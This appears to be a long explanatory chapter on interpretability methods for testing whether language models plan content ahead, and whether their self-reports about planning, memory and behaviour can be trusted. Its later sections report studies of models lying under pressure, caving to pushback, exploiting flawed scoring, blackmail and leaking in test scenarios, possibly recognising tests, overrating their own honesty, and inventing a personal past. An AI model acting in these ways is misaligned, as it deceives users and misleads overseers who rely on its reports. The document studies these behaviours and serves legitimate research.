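A probe can predict the blue boat from a hidden state that has no effect on whether the model writes about it. To find out whether the state matters, a researcher can change it while the model is running and see whether the story changes. This test also requires access to the model's weights, but it is directly relevant to latent planning, which is a claim about what causes the model to produce the words.

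### Two conditions for a plan

Latent planning, as defined earlier, requires a representation that causes later content and shapes the words leading up to that content. Hanna and Ameisen call these two conditions forward and backward planning. The planned content must come later than the next token.

They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so the representation of Austin probably didn't influence that word.

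### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used it on rhyming couplets, with pairs of first lines that mean nearly the same but end in different words, such as one ending in "The children laughed in bliss" and another ending in "The children laughed in joy".

The model first reads the "joy" line, and the researchers save its hidden state at one token and one layer. The model then reads the "bliss" line, and the researchers replace its hidden state at the same token and layer with the saved one before it writes the second line. In one run the second line ended "became a toy", which rhymes with "joy", although "joy" was not in the text the model was continuing. The researchers measure the effect of the patch as the share of second lines that rhyme with the line the saved state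 came from.

A hidden state represents many things at once, so a patch may carry over more than the researcher wants. Ablation can be more selective. Researchers train a helper network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as accountants. Hanna and Ameisen's helper networks have 163,840 features for each layer, and only a few are active at any token. If a feature has activation a and direction d, the researcher can change its strength by a factor c:

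new output = old output + (c − 1) × a × d

Setting c to 0 ablates the feature, which means removing its contribution. Setting it to 5 makes the feature five times as strong.

Steering adds a direction that the researcher has calculated separately, often from the difference between two averages:

steered state = original state + m × (average state before boat stories − average state before other stories)

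Here m sets the strength. The edited descriptions from natural language autoencoders supplied a direction in a similar way. Steering a single early token gives better evidence of a plan than steering every token, as Jung and colleagues did with OLMo, because any later effect must start at that early token.

Any of these changes may disturb the model so much that it writes a different story for reasons unrelated to a plan. The researcher therefore makes a random change of similar size as a control, such as ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features. Ma and Rui also replaced the hidden state with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. These two controls rarely, if ever, produced the other line's rhyme.

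If a researcher inserts a "boat" state and a boat appears in the story, the model can respond to such a state, but it may never produce one by itself. To test whether the model relies on the state, the researcher can remove one that was already there and see whether the boat disappears.

### A rhyme planned at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of the carrot couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 later completed. The model always took the most likely token, so it wrote the same second line each time, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

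Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. The "rabbit" features also supported features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison.

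They then suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. The change made "green" a likely last word when they applied it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads naturally to its last word, as backward planning requires. One published "rabbit" example ends with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning. A tester who injects "boat" should therefore also count endings with related words, such as "dinghy".

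Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their helper network may have missed the features. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their main examples from those successes.

### Planning one word ahead and one line ahead

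Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in the Qwen-3 family of open models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion weights in their study. In their simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" over "a" only if it has already worked out something about the next word. The 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

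The researchers looked for features that were active just before the article and represented the coming noun. Setting these features to zero in cases the models had answered correctly lowered the probability of "an", and making them five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong raised it. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Removing random features occasionally did some harm, but strengthening them did not help.

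When the researchers strengthened the "accountant" feature but froze all the others, its effect on "an" became much weaker. The feature must therefore raise the score of "an" mostly through other features rather than directly, for example through those that promote one article over the other.

A second task shows that a model can represent what is coming without using it. The model has to complete a sentence about a few animals, some of which leave. Small models computed that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog". In the larger models, features for the number led them to write "is".

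In these tasks, the plan spans only one intervening word. Couplets are a harder test because the model has to write most of a line before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention, so 40% is a substantial effect and good evidence of forward planning.

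The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from both. Since the changed words did not clearly make the new rhyme more likely, the researchers found little backward planning.

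Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3 models. They steered the models' internal states at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma2 9B normally ended the second line with "where true joy will sing", but when they steered it towards words like "light", it ended the line with "bathed in a golden light".

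Suppose the model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". To test for preparation, the researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete what remains. If it chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" unusually often, the line itself must lead towards that rhyme. All 23 models did better than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as reliably as ordinary lines led to their own.

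The difference in methods may partly explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering during their comparison, which pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme whichever words came before it. This could have hidden a small effect of the lead-up. Both teams found stronger signs of planning in larger models.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering at the last word may simply make the model behave as if it had read a different word, which it then uses as it writes. The experiments show that the required rhyme influences the next line early, but for most models they do not show a separate plan for a particular ending.

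### Steering ordinary prose

Rhyme constrains which word a model can write at a known position, but most prose doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen therefore took features that had promoted particular rhyming words and strengthened them in the openings of simple children's stories. A continuation counted as successful if it contained the word, stayed coherent, and had a lead-up that changed to suit the word.

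With a "night" feature, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature sometimes produced the phrase "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-weight model, at most 10% of the continuations met all three requirements. Many contained the word where it didn't fit, and some used it repeatedly. The successful lead-ups also tended to be short phrases, so these results are weak evidence about a gift that is set up over several sentences.

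### Which animal enters the story

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether probes like those of Dong and colleagues, which predicted a story's animal from the prompt, had detected a plan. Their test can serve as a template for studying imagined futures.

The researchers took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked each model to add one sentence that introduced a new animal character. The models always chose the most likely token. The researchers kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 of them, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

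They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and averaged it over the four animals. A perfect probe scores 1. Llama-3-8B's scores were between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. Scores were close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 for the rest. Taken alone, these scores suggest that at least some of the models had already chosen an animal.

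The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the first prompt's hidden states at the last token with those of the second, in every layer at once, and let the model write. If those states determined the animal, the new story should have featured the animal from the second prompt's story.

It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Some of those changes may not have come from a plan, because replacing the last token's states also forces the model to begin with the second story's first word. In most cases the model began with that word and still wrote about its original animal.

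Hanna and Ameisen give another reason to doubt that the models had planned. The words before the animal usually suited many animals. One continuation mentions "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words without planning the fox. The second condition would therefore have been in doubt even if the patch had worked.

The result doesn't rule out a plan in every model. Patching worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen-3 models, and Llama-3-8B was the only one that Dong and colleagues also tested. The researchers also point out that several features might determine the animal together, in which case an intervention would have to change them all. Their patch covered every layer but left the rest of the prompt untouched, so the model could still get information from the tokens for "garage" and "car".

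In the blue boat example, a successful probe is a reason to try patching but cannot replace it. The test also shows where to look for preparation. The first half of sentence 12, "I gave my neighbour's daughter the blue", is poor evidence of backward planning because it could lead to a boat, a bicycle or a lantern. An earlier sentence in which the narrator teaches the girl to row would be better evidence.

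### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Ma and Rui compared probing and patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. Their probes predicted the rhyming word well from the state at the line break in the large models of all three families, and the signal grew stronger with model size. But the model may have only copied information about the rhyme from the preceding word to the line break, without using the copy later.

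The patching test used five pairs of first lines, with 20 second lines for each pair. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other first line in the pair when every layer was patched at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

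Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7% there. They continued to rely on the last word of the first line, although many also had a readable copy of the rhyme one token later.

When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers but lost most of its influence around layer 30. The line break then had more influence, and its effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. With only five pairs, the 95% range for that figure is 48% to 78%.

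They traced this handover to attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, but patching the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word shifted the rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter version isolated the information that passed from the last word through these heads to the line break. It shifted the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Patching random sets of five heads had no effect.

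These results concern forward planning, because the researchers measured the final rhyme and not whether the rest of the line prepared for it. They also do not show whether Gemma-3-27B uses the line-break state in the same way when nobody has altered it.

### Planning and improvising on similar tasks

A model can rhyme the same couplet without planning the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that represented "habit" early, affected the words leading up to it, and removed "habit" when suppressed, but found none. Features for sounds and for compulsion combined late in the line, and the features that promoted "habit" affected only the last step.

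The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, while the other 36 fitted neither description clearly. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add an instruction containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the instruction. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvisation within a single program.

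An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for two ways of continuing a formula and followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the wrong one, the model produced the right formula. They conclude that instruction training improves the choice of plans more than it creates the ability to plan.

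Their criteria are easier to meet than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a change in the intermediate words is enough, even if those words did nothing to prepare for the later one. At least one of their examples also looks doubtful. The task was to find a tetrahedral number, and the earliest feature they identified for a "2" in the formula was at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing that feature changed the program, but the model had not yet read which number to find, so the state can't have contained a plan for that formula.

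Strong interventions caused further problems. In another part of the same task, suppressing a feature for an opening bracket made the model repeat the word "the" instead of writing code. This is one of the cases the researchers label "can't say".

### Removing the features of storytelling

An intervention can also remove the boat by making the model worse at telling stories. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are more active in story-like texts. They scored texts from 1 to 5 on how prominently characters act and respond, how clearly events follow one another, and how vividly the text creates a world.

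The researchers found 1,211 such features in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.1% of those available, and 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B. Removing these features from Llama lowered the three scores for its output by between 1.0 and 1.5 points, while removing the same number of random features lowered them by about 0.1 at most. Gemma showed a similar contrast, though random removal did more damage there. Three of the researchers also read 90 unlabelled pairs of Llama's outputs. In 78 pairs, the majority chose the output with random features removed as more story-like.

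In one example, Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. It normally wrote about a narrator who hit a pothole and fell off. With the features for characters and their actions removed, it wrote instructions that began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

The random sets matched the narrative features in number, but not in how active they usually were or which layers they came from. Removing the narrative features might therefore have done more general damage to the models. Llama's results are some evidence against this. Removing the narrative features reduced its accuracy at choosing the right ending of an English story by 6.4 percentage points more than random removal did, but made almost no extra difference on elementary science questions.

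Liu and colleagues show that the models use these features when they write stories. They did not test whether the features determine a particular event. If the same ablation turned the island story into advice about retirement, the boat would disappear because the whole story had, so its absence would not show that the features determine whether a boat appears.

### Testing the blue boat

With the model's reasoning switched off, the tester needs a second opening that is as similar as possible to the first six sentences but usually leads to a different gift. The second narrator lives on the same island but watches the stars on clear evenings, and in the model's continuations often gives away a telescope.

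The tester changes the model's state at the last token of sentence 6 and has the model write 100 continuations in each condition. All the counts are invented.

| Change at the end of sentence 6 | Boat given | Telescope given | Someone takes a ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2 | 41 |
| States from the telescope story | 9 | 24 | 39 |
| States from an unrelated text | 27 | 3 | 40 |
| "Boat" features removed | 12 | 3 | 38 |
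| Equally many random features removed | 29 | 2 | 42 |
| "Island" features removed | 10 | 3 | 12 |

Removing the "boat" features lowers the count by 18, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, while removing random features makes almost no difference. The "boat" features were therefore responsible for some of the boats. The telescope states also make a telescope appear as the gift, whereas the fox states in the animal test rarely made a fox appear.

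The ferry column helps distinguish a plan for the boat from a representation of the place. Removing the "boat" features does not affect the ferries, but removing the "island" features makes both the boat and the ferries less common. If only the "island" features had affected the boat, the result would fit better with forward simulation, or with an ordinary association between islands and boats, than with a plan for this gift.

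The tester still has to check whether the altered states changed the lead-up as well as the gift. Borrowing from Maar and colleagues, the tester deletes the first six sentences of each run, keeps sentences 7 to 11, and has the unaltered model complete "On Sunday I gave my neighbour's daughter the". If the model completes it with a telescope after 22 of the 100 lead-ups written with the telescope states, but after only 3 of the 100 ordinary ones, the altered states have made the model write sentences that lead towards a telescope. If the figures were 4 and 3, the gift would have changed without any clear preparation, as in the Qwen-3 couplets.

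Sentence 9 mentions a boat shed, so from that point the word "boat" is in the prefix and the tester can no longer tell a plan from a response to the text. An early state might also have helped the model write about the shed without representing the gift. To check, the tester can keep the original sentences 7 to 11 fixed, patch the end of sentence 6, and measure the probability of the boat in sentence 12. If the patch no longer changes that probability, its influence on the gift passed entirely through the sentences in between. This could happen whether the early state represented a plan for the gift or only the shed.

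### If nothing changes

Suppose instead that the boat count stays near 30 in every condition. With 100 stories per condition, the difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an effect of 10 points. More stories would solve that problem, but others would remain.

The plan may be spread over many tokens. A patch at the end of sentence 6 leaves the states for "island", "neighbour" and the other earlier tokens unchanged, and later tokens can still use them. The tester can patch more tokens, but each addition makes a positive result less informative. Patching every token of the first six sentences in every layer would be equivalent to giving the model a different opening, so a different ending would be expected.

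The model may also form the plan again after a change at one token, because it still has the original text and can work out the same ending from it in sentence 7. Suppressing "boat" at every later token would prevent this, but would also make the word less likely wherever it might appear, even if the model had never planned it.

Choosing the wrong layer or component can also hide an effect. In Gemma-3-27B, a patch at the line break does little before about layer 30, and the five important heads had no measurable effect when tested one at a time. A test that alters features can also miss an effect because the helper network may not have a feature for the boat.

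A larger model may plan where a smaller one doesn't. A patch at the line break never switched Gemma-3-12B to the other rhyme, but it switched the 27-billion-parameter version two thirds of the time. Size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B behaved like the smaller Gemma. Still, a negative result from an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to the much more capable proprietary models.

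The tester can at least check the method on a case with a known effect, such as the line break in Gemma-3-27B. If the rhyme changes there but the boat in the story does not, a software fault is unlikely to be the reason. We should still expect a plan for the boat to be harder to find. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency, and there may be a hundred tokens between the end of sentence 6 and the boat. None of these studies demonstrated a plan that spanned several sentences of prose.

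## Asking the model how it came by its imagined future

Most of the internal tests require downloadable weights, but anyone can ask a model where the blue boat came from. The model will usually give a fluent answer. It produces the answer as it produced the story, by sampling tokens that fit the prefix, which now includes the finished story. It can therefore easily write a plausible explanation even if it has no access to how the boat arose.

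The model can still answer truthfully, because it can draw on the hidden states from the end of sentence 6 while it answers. If those states represented the boat, the answer might reflect that, and the tester needs to find out whether it does.

### Three questions and how to check the answers

"Did you remember the boat from somewhere?" is a question about stored memory. The tester can check the answer by deleting the suspected text from the prefix or by searching the training data. If the model names a novel, the answer is useful even if unreliable, because the tester can run the memorisation test on that novel. A "no" is less useful, since a model may reproduce a text it can't identify.

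"Had you planned the boat before you reached sentence 12?" is a question about latent planning. If the tester can read the model's reasoning, that may answer it. Otherwise the tester has to alter the model's hidden states. The tester can also branch the story by sampling several continuations from an earlier point. If some of them have no boat, that at least refutes a claim that the boat was certain from the start.

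Asking "Is this what you would really do?" treats the story as a forecast. The model will never own a boat, so a tester can't confirm sentence 12 itself. But a story can imply something about behaviour that the tester can observe. Suppose the narrator tells the neighbour's daughter that her repairs to the boat won't hold, although she is hoping for praise. The tester can put the model in similar situations and count how often it is honest. If the story is about the user, it forecasts what the user will do, so the model's view of itself is irrelevant.

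### When a self-report counts as evidence

Šekrst sets two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence for what it describes. First, "I" must refer to the model that produced the statement. Second, the state that the statement describes must help cause it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining has the same words as a live report, but today's weather played no part in producing it, so a listener can't learn from it whether it is raining now.

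The statement "I had the boat in mind from the start" fails the first condition if "I" still refers to the islander in the story, and the second if the model would have written the same sentence whatever its hidden states were. Researchers can test for causation by changing the hidden state, keeping the prompt the same and checking whether the report changes.

Trained answers give no sign of meeting the second condition. The corpus trace described earlier showed that example conversations supplied phrases such as "As an AI language model", and preference optimisation then rewarded some answers over others. People who choose between two answers see only the text, so nothing in this procedure would detect a model that planned its stories and falsely denied it. "I only predict the next word" is therefore no better as evidence than "I pictured the boat from the beginning". Either may be true,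 but training could have produced both sentences without any connection to how the model writes stories.

Such answers change easily with the prompt, as Šekrst's questions about consciousness show. The released OLMo 2 assistant usually denied being conscious, but when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25 answers. When the prompt asked for one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. The model denied having an inner life in 59% of answers to direct questions and in 92% when the prompt first stated that it had none.

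Šekrst turns the conditions into three tests. The answer should stay the same when only the framing of the question changes, even if the framing contradicts the answer. "I" should refer to the model under every framing. Finally, either no stage of training should have made that wording the default, or the report should demonstrably depend on an internal state that researchers have identified independently. A direction calculated from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers does not meet this requirement, because it may represent only the tendency to give one of those answers.

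People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states. For example, reports of sensations vary with the strength of the stimulus. People can be confidently wrong about why they did something, and Šekrst rejects those reports by the same standard. The conclusion is only that these small models' reports had not met the conditions, and it does not rule out that another model's could.

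### Models predicting their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can forecast their own behavior on nine evaluations. Six covered demographic bias, general knowledge, giving way to user pushback, exploiting a flawed scoring scheme, misusing tools under pressure and lying under pressure. Two more used a simulated airline help desk to count transfers to a human and forbidden changes to bookings. The last used scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail or leak documents.

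Each evaluation has many conditions. In the pushback test, a condition is an exam subject, such as law or physics. The model answers questions in that subject, the user insists on a different answer, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct one. In a separate request, they describe the situation and ask the model how often it would do this in 100 cases. They then calculate the correlation between the predicted rates p and the measured rates b:

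r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here p̄ and b̄ are averages over the conditions. If a model predicts 10%, 20% and 30% where the real rates are 40%, 60% and 80%, r is 1, because the predictions rise linearly with the real rates. The researchers measured separately whether predictions were too high or too low. A model that gave the same answer for every condition scored zero.

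The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these last three entered both with and without reasoning. The researchers chose the wording and settings on one part of the data and calculated the main results once on the rest. The table gives the average correlation with the behaviour of the model under test.

| What the answers are about | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
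|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each describing itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Models given only a description made almost useless predictions about themselves. Giving them the exact questions helped, but questions about AI agents in general then worked about as well as questions about the model itself, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was within the margin of error. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model better than its own answers did.

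Seeing its own record did not give a model an advantage over an outside analyst either. Models that saw their measured behaviour in other conditions reached 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. Each model's answers also correlated about as well with the other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model for it to predict. They nearly did on general knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On the airline tasks, up to 97% was, and the models still predicted themselves poorly. But those tasks are long interactions and the models saw only the opening, so the difficulty of forecasting a conversation may explain part of the failure.

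Models consistently made more favorable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the evaluation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. On general knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the analyses they had specified in advance.

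Frontier models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models did, though the comparison could not rule out a modest advantage. The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

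Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text. They also point out that a rate across many situations exists only in how the weights respond to all those situations, and that a model doesn't represent it while processing any one prompt. A hidden state could contain a plan for the next line of a poem, which the model could then report, but it may not contain how often the model would be honest.

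Some frontier models almost never did anything harmful, which left no variation to predict, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the tests. The self-predictions contained a little information that the other models' average behaviour lacked, but it could have come from reading the questions carefully rather than from self-knowledge.

### Taking the self out of the island story

A tester can also use the question about AI agents in general as a control for an imagined future. To apply it to the honest islander, the tester writes 20 situations in which someone hopes for undeserved praise and asks the model how often it would be honest in each. In separate conversations, the tester asks the same model how often "a capable AI assistant" would be honest, and asks several other models about themselves. The original model then responds to each situation 50 times, and a grader counts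 the honest responses. The figures below are invented.

| What the answers are about | Correlation with the model's behaviour | Average predicted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.31 | 84% |
| A capable AI assistant | 0.33 | 70% |
| Other models, each describing itself | 0.36 | 82% |

Suppose the model is actually honest 62% of the time. Its answers about itself then overestimate its honesty by 22 points, compared with 8 for the general question, and they are no better than its other answers at picking out the situations in which it is honest. The honest islander would then be a flattering picture of AI assistants rather than a forecast about this model. With 20 situations, the three correlations are too close to rank. A correlation of 0.8 for the answers about itself and 0.3 for the others would suggest that the model has some knowledge specific to itself, which the tester could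 check with new situations.

The control is harder to use on details such as the sea. "Describe the life of an AI assistant in twenty years" may produce a story about data centres, while "describe your life" produces one about an islander, as OLMo 2's human diaries suggest. The difference between the answers would then come from the genre. A better control is to send "describe your life in twenty years" to other models. If they put the narrator by the sea about as often, the sea is not evidence of anything particular to the first model.

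### Inventing a past

Questions about memory carry an extra risk, because models sometimes invent a personal past. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) measured this in long conversations. It found almost no cases at first, when the user pressed the model to be a source of support. When the user instead described a real experience and asked the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented something about its own past in about 40% of turns, including pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

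| Condition | Share of turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| User invites the model to share, written reasoning | 39% |
| User invites the model to share, visible reply | 36% |
| Same kind of conversation, plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| With an instruction not to claim a past | 1% |

An unrelated instruction had no such effect, so the reduction came from what the other instruction prohibited, not merely from adding a rule. The model also invented a past under the plain prompt, without being given a special role. The invented past was about as common in the reasoning as in the reply, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed a more truthful account.

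Chen calls this deception whether or not it harms the user. It also fits the earlier definition of confabulation, since the measurement does not show any intent to deceive. A tester who says "My grandfather had a blue boat. Does yours come from a memory too?" invites this kind of reply. Telling the model not to claim a past would probably prevent such replies, but it would not make the model better at identifying a training text.

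### Detecting an injected concept

The strongest evidence that models can sometimes report on their internal states comes from experiments that alter those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) used steering to add concepts to the hidden states of several Claude models and asked the models whether they detected them.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own words.

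Lindsey requires a model's report on its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state. Third, this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. That requirement is hard to meet when the model is asked about the boat, because the whole story is already in the prefix and the model can infer a likely explanation by reading it. Lindsey also requires the model to represent internally that it is in that state, which the experiments did not demonstrate directly.

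### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question of whether the model planned the boat. The researchers asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but they prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

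The researchers then repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often. Injecting the concept later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model's answer therefore depended partly on its states before the word appeared, not only on rereading the text.

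This is good evidence that a report about intention can depend on an earlier internal state. But the model had not chosen the word, so its "yes" was wrong, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A model's answer about whether it meant to write "boat" might therefore be connected to its earlier states even if its explanation of why is invented. The experiment also concerns one word and the states just before it, whereas a plan for the boat would have to span several sentences.

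G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed up with longer prefilled text. They measured entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours a few next tokens and high when it spreads its probability widely:

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

The researchers compared five chat models, giving each one answers written by itself and by the others. Every model had lower entropy on its own text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. Given an open-ended prompt, chat models also narrowed down the topic of their answer before the first word, while models with only pretraining did not. When the researchers prefilled an answer on a different topic, the model's entropy rose.

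A narrow range of topics suggests that a model asked about its life may already strongly favour an island before it writes anything, though it does not amount to a private choice. When the researchers asked models outright whether someone had prefilled their answer, the models could often tell, but they used a different mechanism that became active only just before they gave their verdict. A model's hidden states may therefore register that a text is unlike its own even if the model doesn't use that signal when asked about the text.

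### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection worked best when the model answered as a trained assistant. The dispute is mainly about what the models detect.

An injection makes a model's internal state unusual, so "someone altered my states" and "something is odd here" are true in the same trials. To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the hidden states alone and used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

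Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern when they could choose only between an injection and no injection, but they also often reported an injection when the prompt was merely odd. When a third option for a manipulated prompt was added, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original result and also failed the three-option version. These results are consistent with a general ability to notice irregularities. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original experiments, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection.

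*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for yes-or-no results: the injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general. Lindsey had tested for this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This bias may therefore affect some models and not others.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before the model's layers had processed them, did at least as well. The classifier serves as the same control as the text-only baseline for a probe. If another system can explain the boat equally well from the text, a good explanation is no evidence that the model used its own hidden states to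 produce it.

Their criticism applies less directly to the "bread" experiment, where the question is about a particular word and the timing of the injection varies. Even so, the model may only detect that the word fits what it was about to write, without representing anything as an intention. That limited ability would still be useful for the boat, since it would connect the answer to what the model had been preparing. But Lindsey's 20% success rate came from injections at the best strength and layer, and a natural plan may be much weaker. Newer models may also do better than those Lindsey tested.

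### How to put the questions

The question "When did you decide on the boat?" assumes that the model made a decision. A neutral version is "How did the boat come to be in the story?", which the tester presents with four answers in random order: "I took it from a particular text", "I had it in view before sentence 12", "I arrived at it in sentence 12" and "I can't tell". The tester asks the model to choose immediately, because a long answer gives it more of its own text to draw on.

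The tester then repeats the question with different framings. One version first states that language models write without any plan, and another first states that they plan their stories carefully. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly varied the wording when asking models whether they had written their own earlier turns. If the answer changes to match the framing, it fails the first of Šekrst's tests.

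The tester should ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation that ends just after the story, with many runs of each question. If the tester asks about memory and then about planning in the same copy, the answer about memory becomes part of the prefix, and the model may keep its later answers consistent with it, as a chatbot does when playing twenty questions.

The most informative control is a story by another model that also contains the gift of a boat. When the application resends the conversation, a developer can often replace the model's own story with the other model's. The table shows how many times out of 100 the model chooses "I had it in view before sentence 12" in each condition. These counts are invented.

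| Framing | Its own story | Another model's story |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61 | 58 |
| "Language models write without a plan" | 12 | 11 |
| "Language models plan carefully" | 93 | 94 |

The model answers that it had the boat in mind about equally often whether or not it wrote the story. The difference in the neutral condition is 3 points, with a standard error of about 7, while changing the framing shifts the answers by about 80 points. The tester should therefore ignore the answers, including the denials in the second row.

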